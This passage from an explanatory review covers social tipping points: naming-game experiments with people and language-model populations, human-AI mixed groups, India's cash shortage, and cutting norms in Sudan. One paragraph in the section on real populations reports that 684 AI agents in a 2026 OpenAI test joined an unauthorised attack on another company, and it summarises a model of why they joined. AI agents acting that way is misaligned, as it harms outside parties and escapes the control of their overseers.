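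This is good evidence against a threshold of 10% in this setting, because every minority was larger than 15% and half of them failed. It is less precise about where the threshold lies, because the largest minority that failed made up 21% of its group, the smallest that succeeded made up 25%, and nobody tested the sizes in between. The games were also short, averaging about 45 rounds. In the model, minorities of 25% to 30% do not always win in that time, but nearly all of them would within 100 rounds.

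### Why 25% is not a constant

Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25% threshold to hold everywhere. In their model, it depends on how much people remember and which name they prefer, and the table gives solutions to the equation above for other memory lengths and preferences. Someone who prefers one name chooses it when its share of the remembered names, multiplied by its value, is larger than the same product for the other name.

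| Names remembered | Value of the new name | Critical committed fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Same as the old one | 11% |
| 12 | Same as the old one | 24% |
| 100 | Same as the old one | 39% |
| 12 | Twice the old one | just under 10% |
| 12 | Half the old one | 43% |

In the simulations, population size hardly affected the threshold. It stayed at 24.2% from 1,000 to 100,000 agents, and in smaller groups chance only made it less sharp.

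The 25% result applies to people who remember about a dozen encounters and don't care which name wins. Changing a name that a group had used for decades, or was attached to, would take a larger minority, and a smaller one would be enough if it were promoting something better.

The confederates also faced no penalty for deviating, whereas people who break a real norm often do. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied groups without confederates. Members' preferences gradually moved away from the established norm, and each member had to weigh the benefit of abandoning it against the penalty for not conforming. A threshold model of the kind Granovetter proposed correctly predicted whether the norm would change in 96% of the groups.

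This is harder to do outside a laboratory. VoxEU's *social tipping points and forecasting norm change* explains that observers usually can't tell whether a norm still reflects what people want or persists after losing their support. In the experiment, the researchers controlled both the preferences and the costs.

When group members chose the penalty for non-conformity themselves, they set it too high, and harmful norms survived. The people who started a change tended to tolerate risk better and dislike conformity more than others. Lowering the penalty for going first could therefore achieve as much as recruiting more activists. If the share of committed people needed to change a norm depends on that penalty, no single percentage can be right for every norm.

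### Conventions among language models

Since 2025, researchers have run the same games with populations of language models. Most of the models were small or already old when the results appeared, so the exact numbers may not apply to the strongest current systems.

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) built populations of 24 copies of one model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1. In each interaction, two agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt included its last five interactions but left out the fact that the agent belonged to a population.

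All four kinds of population settled on one letter, three of them within 15 rounds. They settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference.

The researchers traced this bias in Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M. With an empty memory, an agent chose M 50.8% of the time, not significantly different from 50%. After a match, it nearly always repeated its choice, and after a mismatch it nearly always switched. By the third interaction, the average probability of choosing M was 56%.

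The reason is that agents treated mirror-image histories differently. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85% of the time. When the two letters were swapped throughout that history, it chose Q only 45% of the time. As M spread, agents met it more often in successful interactions, and the population settled on M. Testing a single agent with no history would not have revealed this difference.

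Ashery and colleagues call the favoured name *strong* and the other *weak*. The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention depends heavily on which name the population has adopted. A single committed agent among 48, or 2%, could overturn a weak convention in a Llama 3 population. In a Llama 2 population, one change required a committed majority of 67%. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their weak convention without any committed agents.

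These figures also depend on how long the researchers waited, because for most of the models a minority counted as large enough only if it won within 30 rounds. Centola and colleagues counted a success when more than half of the other players had switched. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) defines the threshold as the smallest fraction that overturns the convention in at least half of 200 runs. Two published thresholds can therefore differ partly because their definitions differ.

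### Group size and memory

Collective bias becomes more decisive in larger groups. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied populations of Phi-4, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B choosing between two words. To make large populations practical to simulate, they recorded each model's probability of choosing either word for every possible memory. There are only 1,365 possible memories of up to five interactions, so a simulation can look up the probability of an agent's next choice instead of querying the model.

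For one pair of words, the share of GPT-4o populations that settled on the strong word rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the groups grew. In small groups, chance can establish either word before the bias has much effect, but chance averages out in large groups, so those that reach agreement always settle on the strong word. The size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A test with 24 agents could therefore suggest that both outcomes are possible when a large deployment would always produce the same one.

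The direction of the bias was also hard to predict from individual preferences. Given the words "her" and "his", individual agents from all four models had nearly identical preferences, but Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her", while GPT and Llama populations settled on "his".

The equation for an infinite population has the same structure as dx/dt = F(x) − x, but it follows the share of agents in each memory state:

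dxₖ/dt = Σ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j) − xₖ

Here Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i ends up with memory k after meeting one with memory j, and the sum runs over all pairs. For most models and word pairs, either only consensus on the strong word was stable, or consensus on either word was stable. When both were stable, the strong word won because a population with empty memories started on the side of the boundary that leads to consensus on the strong word.

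Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, added committed agents to this equation. If they make up a share p of the population, the steady state satisfies

xₖ = Σ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j) + p·Σ xᵢQₖ(i)

where Qₖ(i) is the probability of moving from memory i to memory k after meeting a committed agent. The sums leave out the committed agents, whose memories never change. The researchers solved the equation for every pairing of eight words, using four fairly small models: Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-4, Llama-3.2-3B and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

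The thresholds often differed greatly between the two directions. In the DeepSeek population, a committed minority of 3% could replace one word with another, but the reverse change required more than 63%. For a different pair, the two thresholds were 21% and 29%. Some conventions collapsed without any committed agents, and some could not be established by a committed group of any size. In some Llama populations, the agents could not maintain a stable consensus on either word.

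The critical committed fraction therefore depends on both the current convention and the one the minority promotes, so a single population can have several. The same convention may be much easier to replace with one alternative than with another. Flint and colleagues also found that a population sometimes reaches a convention more easily by first adopting an intermediate one, although this is uncommon.

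### Conformity when agents see the whole group

Agents in the naming game learn about the group one partner at a time. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) instead showed each agent a list of everyone else's current opinions and asked it to choose one of two opinions. The agents had no memory, even of their own previous choice. The study used 100 pairs of opinions, ranging from cats versus dogs to gun ownership versus gun control.

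The nine models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 in two sizes, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 in two sizes each, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 mini. For almost every model and pair of opinions, the probability of choosing the first opinion fitted

½[1 + tanh(b(m + h))]

which is the response curve from Brock and Durlauf's model of noisy choice. As before, m runs from −1 to +1, b measures conformity and h measures the bias toward one opinion. Brock and Durlauf assumed this curve for people, while De Marzo and colleagues measured it.

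Once b and h are known for a model and a pair of opinions, the formula for the tipping point predicts whether a group can stay with the opinion it is biased against. The formula predicted that this was possible for over 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. The researchers then tested 20 pairs for each model, starting groups with 95% of agents holding the disfavoured opinion. The predicted boundary correctly separated the groups that kept this opinion from those that switched back to the favoured one.

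They also added committed agents, which they call *stubborn*. If there are z of them for every regular agent and they all hold the first opinion, regular agents respond to an overall average of (m + z)/(1 + z) instead of m. At a fixed point,

m = tanh(b((m + z)/(1 + z) + h))

The table gives the smallest stubborn group that tips a population away from the second opinion when b = 2.

| Bias toward the first opinion (h) | Stubborn agents per 100 regular agents | Stubborn share of everyone |
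|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 4 | 4% |
| 0 | 19 | 16% |
| −0.2 | 40 | 28% |

A modest bias can make the threshold seven times as large in one direction as in the other. This would produce the kind of asymmetry found in the naming game, although the bias there also depends on what each agent remembers.

The measured tipping points followed the predictions closely on average, with considerable scatter between cases. The populations also showed hysteresis. In one test with 50 regular Gemma agents, 35 stubborn ones changed the majority opinion on a question about gender, and the change lasted after they left. A temporary campaign can therefore have a permanent effect even though individual agents remember nothing, because each agent's next choice depends on the others' current choices. For renewable energy against non-renewable energy, however, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect, because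 the bias was too strong for a second stable state to exist.

De Marzo and colleagues say a group shows collective misalignment when it holds the opposite opinion to the one it would reach if it started evenly split. This is a broad use of "misalignment", since it would include a group that switched from tea to coffee. The agents saw only a list of opinions, which probably made them conform more than they would if they had facts or a task to consider.

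The experiments also ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off or minimised in the models that can reason before answering, which may have affected the results. In Itkin's copy of the simulated economy EconAgent, asking DeepSeek to reason first changed the correlation between unemployment and inflation from −0.43 to −0.73.

### Why some large groups cannot agree

In an earlier study of the same kind of game, Giordano De Marzo, Claudio Castellano and David Garcia found that conformity weakened as groups grew. Above a critical size, about 50 agents for Llama 3 70B, the group no longer reached a consensus.

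The tanh equation alone can't explain a critical group size, because when there is no bias, it allows consensus whenever b is above 1, whatever the size of the population. A critical size can exist only if b falls as the group grows, and Itkin proposes that it falls because agents have trouble reading long lists. In tests, six models easily identified a 75% to 25% majority at any group size, but small majorities became harder for them to detect as the list grew longer.

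| Model | How b changes with group size | Critical group size |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 | Stays very high | none |
| DeepSeek-chat | Stays at about 1.9 | none |
| GPT-4o | Falls | about 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B | Falls | about 1,600 |

Itkin then gave GPT-4o the number of agents on each side along with the list. Its conformity no longer fell with group size, and the critical size disappeared. GPT-4o also showed no decline as groups grew when it was asked only which opinion was more common. This suggests a slightly different explanation from Itkin's, since the model could apparently identify the majority when asked but made less use of it when choosing an opinion.

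Either way, the limit comes from how agents get information about the group, not from the group's dynamics. A designer could remove the limit by displaying a running total. That would help a group agree, but could also help it keep an opinion its members are biased against.

### Groups that mix different models

Each of these populations consisted of copies of one model. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed large, medium and small models from the same family, with eight of each size in every group of 24 agents. The models included recent ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5. Each size started with its memories full of a different meaningless five-letter label, so the three sizes began in complete disagreement.

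In all seven families tested, the group settled on the most capable model's label more often than on either of the others. In groups of 12 agents from a larger model and 12 from a smaller one, the larger model's label won 81% of the time for Claude and 67% for GPT-5. The labels of three models of similar size from different families won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, so no model's label clearly dominated.

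Minegishi and colleagues describe the process with a replicator equation in which each label has a strength w. With two labels, the first one grows when

w₁x₁ > w₂x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the shares of agents using each label. The fitted strengths for the largest and smallest Gemma 4 models were 3.44 and 2.52. With these values, the critical mass for the larger model's label is 2.52/(3.44 + 2.52), or 42%, and the smaller model's label needs 58%.

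Larger models have this advantage because they more consistently repeat the majority label in their memory, and a few labels from other agents change their choices less. They act partly like committed agents without being instructed to. A few agents running a stronger model could therefore have disproportionate influence.

### Groups of people and AI agents

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in groups that included people. Groups of 24 played 40 rounds of a game in which random pairs described the same abstract shape and then saw each other's descriptions. The AI agents used a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. The researchers measured consensus by how similar the final descriptions were, with 1 meaning identical.

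| Share of AI agents | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 33% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.73 |

When a group had only a few agents, they adapted to the people and slightly strengthened the consensus. At intermediate shares of agents, neither side fully adapted to the other. At 75%, the people moved toward the agents, whose descriptions had been similar from the start and changed little. People-led groups used words such as "rabbit" and "sit" in their descriptions, while agent-led groups listed triangles and squares. People agreed less with the final description when there were more agents, even though they had come to use it.

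The exact shares at which these changes happen are uncertain. The 12.5% condition included only three agents and the 75% condition only six people, so each result seems to come from a single group, and groups differ by chance. A smaller Qwen model disrupted the consensus much less at the same 33% share.

When the researchers told agents making up a third of the group to keep to their own descriptions, the final consensus was 10% weaker than with ordinary agents, though the stubborn agents had more influence on its content. In the naming game, where players choose between two names, a committed third would have won everyone over, but people describing a shape can always find another way to put it.

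People in these groups were less willing to copy a description if they thought an AI had written it, except when agents were in a large majority. This reluctance may not extend to other kinds of cooperation. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) tested whether people in groups of four would cooperate less when the fourth member was labelled as an AI. The group's behaviour predicted cooperation but the label did not, contrary to the researchers' expectation.

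People and AI agents can also respond differently to the same information when choices are strategic substitutes. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), players choose between roads that become slower as more drivers use them. After the same tip and warning, people tended to take the less crowded road and GPT agents tended to avoid it. The study also included 24 mixed rooms of 20 players, each with 5, 10 or 15 agents. But rooms with more places for people filled first, so differences between the rooms could partly reflect who arrived early.

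## Measuring social feedback in real populations

In the naming-game experiments, researchers decided who met whom and who promoted which name. Outside the laboratory, people choose their friends, employers and neighbourhoods, and whatever guides those choices may also affect what they adopt.

Suppose half of a city's residents like gadgets and have a 60% chance of installing a new app, while the other half have a 5% chance. Nobody influences anyone else's choice, but 90% of each person's friends share that person's taste. On average, 51% of an adopter's friends will have the app, compared with 24% of a non-adopter's friends. An observer who knew only who had the app and who was friends with whom could easily conclude that the app spreads by word of mouth.

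*Homophily* is the tendency of similar people to form ties. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, show that separating the effects of homophily from those of influence requires strong assumptions. Knowing who adopted first doesn't solve the problem. When friends share tastes that aren't in the data, one friend's early adoption indicates the other's taste, and so predicts the other's adoption even without any influence.

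People may also adopt together because the same event affects them all, such as an advertising campaign or a price cut, so even a sudden rush doesn't prove that they are following one another. In July 2026, 684 AI agents in an OpenAI test joined an unauthorised attack on another company, and most of the agents on a shared message board joined within a day. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) explains this rush without the mutual encouragement seen in a bank run. In its model, agents hold different beliefs about how their work will be graded, and each joins once its belief is strong enough to make joining worthwhile. Public discoveries lowered the required strength, so many agents crossed their thresholds at about the same time. In the basic version, participation by others makes waiting more attractive. The model takes the discoveries, which a few coordinating agents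 made, as given, so it explains how the other agents responded to them but not their timing.

### The reflection problem

Comparing whole groups raises another difficulty, which the economist Charles Manski named the reflection problem in 1993. A group's average behaviour may influence its members, but it also consists of their behaviour, so an observer who sees the two change together can't tell which is causing the other to change. Someone who knew nothing about mirrors would have the same difficulty with a person and their reflection.

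Suppose the response curve in each city is a straight line,

F(x) = a + Jx

where a is the share who would adopt if nobody else did and J is the strength of influence. Adoption settles at a/(1 − J). If one city has 20% adoption and another has 60%, there may be no influence, with a equal to 20% and 60%. But J could also be 0.5, with a equal to 10% and 30%. The adoption shares are the same in both cases, but a campaign that raises a by 5 points would raise adoption by 5 points in the first case and 10 in the second.

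Regressing each resident's choice on their city's adoption share can't show whether residents influence each other. The slope is 1 whether or not they do, because the share is the average of the choices. Data on incomes may not show this either, since a richer city might have more adopters because residents influence each other or because it has better phone coverage.

Researchers therefore look for something that changes adoption by some people and is otherwise unrelated to the choices of the rest. The experiments on protest turnout in Hong Kong created such a change deliberately, and the Costa Rican study of SINPE Móvil used mass layoffs. When no such change is available, researchers usually compare people who are as similar as possible.

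### Influence among Yahoo users

Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009), in *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, made such a comparison in an instant-messaging network of 27.4 million Yahoo users. They followed the adoption of Yahoo! Go, a mobile service, for five months after its launch in July 2007.

The share of adopters among a user's contacts was five times as high for adopters of the service as for non-adopters. Friends were also two to six times as likely to adopt within two days of each other as they would have been with randomly shuffled adoption dates. Both patterns initially suggested that the service was highly contagious.

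The researchers then estimated each user's probability of having a friend who had adopted, using 46 characteristics of the user and their network, including age, location, type of phone and the kinds of pages they read. They matched each user who had such a friend with a user who was equally likely to have one but didn't, and compared how often the two groups adopted.

In the first two-week comparison, users with at least one adopting friend were nine times as likely to adopt as randomly chosen users, but only about three times as likely as matched users. Overall, Aral and colleagues found that the usual methods overestimated influence by 300% to 700%. Among adopters who had an adopting friend, influence could account for at most 49.8% of adoptions, and homophily explained the rest.

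The bias was largest early in the launch, because the first adopters were especially similar to one another. Because groups with many adopters were also groups of especially similar people, the random comparison made each additional adopting friend seem to add more influence than the last, as one might expect in a complex contagion. After matching, each additional adopting friend added the same amount of influence or less.

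The figure of 49.8% is an upper limit because friends may also see the same advertisements or share tastes that Yahoo didn't record. It also applies to a product that people could use without their friends having it, so influence could be stronger for a payment app.

Even genuine social influence may be too weak to create a critical mass. Krueger and colleagues report evidence from California that one more solar installation raises the probability of a further adoption by nearly one percentage point. Solar panels would have a critical mass only if, at some level of adoption, one installation directly caused more than one further adoption in total.

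### India's cash shortage

The best evidence that social feedback can make a temporary shock have lasting effects comes from India. On the evening of 8 November 2016, the government announced that the two highest-value banknotes, which made up 86.4% of the value of cash in circulation, would stop being legal tender at midnight. People could deposit the old notes at banks, but new ones were scarce, and the amount of cash in circulation fell by almost half that month. Supplies were roughly back to normal by February 2017.

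Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti (2023), in *Shocks and Technology Adoption*, studied merchants who used India's largest electronic wallet. Joining was free and required only a phone and a bank account. The number of transactions more than doubled in the first week of the cash shortage, kept growing fast for a month, and did not fall back after cash returned.

National figures can't show that the shortage caused this, because the government was also promoting electronic payments. The researchers therefore compared 512 districts. New banknotes reached the public through certain bank branches, known as *currency chests*. The shortage was worse in districts where the banks that ran these branches held a smaller share of deposits, because residents had to wait longer for new notes.

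In districts whose exposure to the shortage was one standard deviation higher, the value of wallet payments rose by 55% more and the number of merchants using the wallet rose by 20% more. The gap was still there in the spring. More exposed districts were also more rural and had smaller populations, but the researchers controlled for this, and adoption had not been growing at a different rate there before November.

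Merchants might simply keep a wallet they have already set up, but Crouzet and colleagues show that complementarities should have two further effects that setup costs alone wouldn't produce:

- New merchants should keep joining at a higher rate after the shortage ends, because the larger network now attracts them.
- The response should be stronger where more people already use the wallet.

The first prediction held. In the more exposed districts, more new merchants were still joining throughout the spring.

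To test the second, the researchers used the distance to the nearest city where the wallet was already common. Comparing districts with high and low initial adoption would have run into the reflection problem, since merchants in high-adoption districts might simply like new technology. Within the same state, each additional 50 kilometres reduced the growth in payments by 19%. If people near these cities were just keener on technology, distance would probably also have predicted the growth of mobile phones, bank accounts or online loans, but it didn't.

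Merchants who had used the wallet before November doubled their transactions by May. They had little left to learn about how well it worked, so learning from other merchants is unlikely to explain their increase, though it may have influenced newer users. In a small survey of people who took up electronic payments during the shortage, 75% said one reason was that more of the shops or customers they dealt with were using them, and 44% said they had learned about them from friends or family.

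### How much of the growth came from feedback

To estimate the size of the feedback, Crouzet and colleagues fitted a model in which a merchant earns M from accepting cash and

0.974 + 0.062x

from accepting the wallet, where x is the adoption share and M is normally 1. The wallet is 2.6% less profitable than cash if nobody else uses it and 3.6% more profitable if everyone does. The shortage temporarily lowered M by about 21%.

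By the end of May, adoption had risen by about 6.5 percentage points, on a scale where 100% is the level in the five districts with the most adoption. Without complementarities, the model predicts that the rise would have been about 45% smaller and that adoption would already have been falling by then.

The 45% estimate depends on how long the incentive to avoid cash lasted, because the model attributes growth after the shortage mainly to complementarities. If the incentive had taken eight months to fade instead of three, complementarities would account for about 25%. Withdrawals from cash machines returned to their old level soon after January, which supports the shorter period. The evidence that some feedback exists is therefore stronger than the evidence for its exact size.

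In the model, a cash shortage that was one-third smaller but faded more slowly, with the same total shortfall, would have raised adoption by 8.8 points after three years instead of 6.4. A short push mainly helps places that already have some users, so it can widen the gap between districts. Higher adoption does not make the policy a success, because households in the more exposed districts also cut their spending.

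### A predicted tipping point in Sudan

Social feedback can also be weaker than a policy assumes. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, the political scientist Gerry Mackie argued that female genital cutting persists as a convention of the marriage market, in which families cut their daughters because they expect other families to want cut wives for their sons. In the later *Female Genital Cutting*, Mackie proposed that a critical mass of families pledge together to stop. Development agencies adopted the idea and organised public declarations at which families promised to abandon the practice.

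Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, express the theory as a simple game. A marriage is worth b to each family but happens only if both follow the same practice, and cutting costs a family c. If a share x of families cut, cutting is worth bx − c and not cutting is worth b(1 − x). The two are equal when

x = (b + c) / (2b)

If c is a fifth of b, the threshold is 60%. Every family does better by cutting when the rate is above 60% and by stopping when it is below. Communities should therefore have cutting rates near 0% or 100%, with a clear gap between the two groups.

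The researchers tested this in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira, with about 2,300 girls who were starting primary school in 2013. Parents might not answer truthfully, so the researchers used questions from the girls' routine medical examinations and photographs of their feet, because families there apply henna when a girl is cut.

One community had an estimated rate of 100%. All the others were in between, with no gap in the distribution. A statistical model in which every community has its own rate fitted far better than one with only two types of community.

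Families might still have been coordinating within separate marriage groups in the same community, in which case attitudes should have divided into two camps. The researchers gave 2,260 adults a test that measured how quickly they associated cut and uncut girls with positive or negative words. The scores formed a single peak, both overall and within each community. The scores also reflected behaviour, since communities with more positive attitudes toward uncut girls had lower cutting rates.

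These results rule out the simple version of the theory in Gezira, but Efferson and colleagues stress that some families do care about marriage prospects. The theory predicts a gap because it assumes the same benefits and drawbacks for every family. In an interview with Koldas (2020), in *Beyond the Tipping Point*, the economist Lindsey Novak argues that families have different thresholds. One might stop once half the community has stopped, while another waits for 70%. Using data on five generations of women in Burkina Faso, Novak concludes that some communities have a tipping point, while others have a stable intermediate rate.

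Granovetter's model allows for both. Suppose the share of families willing to cut is a + 0.4x, where x is the share who currently cut and a ranges from 6% to 54% across communities. Stable cutting rates would then range continuously from 10% to 90%. Families would influence one another, but no community would have a critical mass. If a campaign persuaded some families to stop, others would follow, but the practice wouldn't disappear without further persuasion.

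The University of Zurich, where several of the Sudan researchers worked, warned that public declarations could simply bring together the families already inclined to stop and have little effect on the rest.

The researchers later tried to change private attitudes instead. They made films about a Sudanese family that disagrees about cutting and tested them with 7,729 people in 122 communities (Efferson, Vogt and Fehr, *The Seduction of Applied Conformity*). A week later, the film that covered both personal values and marriage prospects had clearly improved attitudes toward uncut girls compared with a film that didn't mention cutting. The experiment didn't measure whether families stopped cutting.

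Coordination may be more important elsewhere, or for the choice between different forms of cutting. *A Stepping Stone Approach to Norm Transitions* (Gulesci, Jindani and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Somalia a milder form has almost completely replaced a more severe one. A study that recorded only whether girls were cut would miss this change. Gulesci and colleagues say that a milder practice could be a step toward ending cutting but could also become the new norm.

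### Early-warning signals

Comparing communities can show whether several stable states exist. Researchers can look at how a single population recovers from small disturbances to tell whether it is approaching a fold.

The pull toward a stable state weakens near a fold, so the population recovers more slowly from each disturbance. It is still recovering from one when the next arrives, which makes fluctuations grow and each month's adoption share more similar to the previous month's.

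The table shows these signs for the app from the first section, in a city of 10,000 people. The high fixed point disappears when the median threshold reaches 0.5.

| Median threshold | Stable adoption share | Time for a disturbance to halve | Correlation between successive months | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 80% | 1.2 months | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| 0.48 | 64% | 2.5 months | 0.76 | 0.9 |
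| 0.49 | 60% | 3.5 months | 0.82 | 1.1 |
| 0.499 | 53% | 11 months | 0.94 | 2.0 |

The same signs should appear before a low-adoption state disappears. If electric cars were close to taking over a market, for example, their share would take longer to fall back after a sales promotion ended.

Much of the evidence comes from lakes, which can change from clear to murky as nutrients build up. In one experiment that Krueger and colleagues describe, researchers altered a lake's food web and saw warning signs more than a year before the change was complete. In another, they stopped adding nutrients when the indicators crossed preset limits, and a developing algal bloom reversed. The results were less clear in five natural lakes with well-documented shifts. Indicators often gave a warning, sometimes years ahead, but agreed poorly with each other.

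### False alarms and missed transitions

Adoption data are likely to produce false alarms. If petrol prices become more volatile, sales of electric cars will probably fluctuate more, even if the market is no closer to a fold. Recovery from a disturbance can also slow when no jump is approaching. In the tanh model with b = 0.9 and no private advantage, a disturbance takes about seven months to halve if people reconsider once a month, although the population has only one stable state.

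A growing market is even harder to interpret because adoption isn't fluctuating around a fixed level. In the Bass model with p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, the gap between the adoption share with and without a brief promotion widens until 46% of people have adopted, then shrinks. The Bass model has neither a critical mass nor a fold, but the widening gap could be mistaken for a loss of stability.

Analysts can also miss real changes, especially when they have little data. In the table, the correlation between successive months rises from 0.55 to 0.76 as the median threshold goes from 0.40 to 0.48. If an analyst estimated each correlation from five years of monthly data, the difference would be only about one and a half times its standard error, so chance could easily produce a difference that large or hide a real one.

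Some transitions happen without warning. Krueger and colleagues distinguish changes that occur as a system slowly approaches a fold from those caused by a large shock or by conditions changing too fast for the system to keep up. India's cash shortage was a large shock, and no one could have predicted from wallet use in October 2016 that the government would cancel most of the country's cash in November.

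A population's makeup also affects how much warning it gives before collective action. Krueger and colleagues compare Granovetter's model to a bundle of fibres under an increasing load. When a fibre breaks, the others carry its share. If the fibres' strengths vary moderately, the bundle suffers larger and larger partial failures before it collapses. But if they are equally strong, the first few breaks can destroy the bundle without warning. By analogy, a crowd whose members have nearly identical thresholds might stay completely quiet until everyone acts.

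Warning signs are therefore most useful when conditions change slowly, there is a long record to compare with, and other evidence already suggests a second stable state. Even then, they don't show what the new state will be or whether people will prefer it.

### Too many tipping points

Researchers have criticised work on social change for using "tipping point" too freely. Krueger and colleagues point out that a change can be abrupt without being a tipping point. Sales of a product can rise suddenly because its price fell, without any feedback between buyers.

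Krueger and colleagues also note that one influential theory of energy transitions, the *multi-level perspective*, uses these ideas mostly as metaphors. It describes how new technologies develop in small niches and eventually replace established systems, but it relies on case studies and has no formal model to predict when this will happen. A government can't work out how large a subsidy must be, or whether it can ever stop paying it, just by calling such a change a tipping point.

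A stronger claim requires identifying the feedback and showing either that two different adoption shares can persist under the same conditions or that a temporary change had a lasting effect. The Indian study showed such a lasting effect. Public declarations against cutting relied on the theory that two different shares can persist, and agencies were spending millions of dollars a year on programmes based on it before anyone had properly checked whether communities divided into two groups.

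Even a well-measured tipping point may change over time. Early studies of American neighbourhoods found no universal share of Black residents at which white residents left. Later work found that neighbourhoods did change sharply, but at shares that differed between cities and were linked to racial attitudes. According to Krueger and colleagues, data from 1970 to 2010 suggest that the link with attitudes weakened over that period, and tipping came to depend more on whether people could find housing elsewhere. A city relying on an old estimate could therefore have misjudged both the share at which white residents would leave and their reason for leaving.
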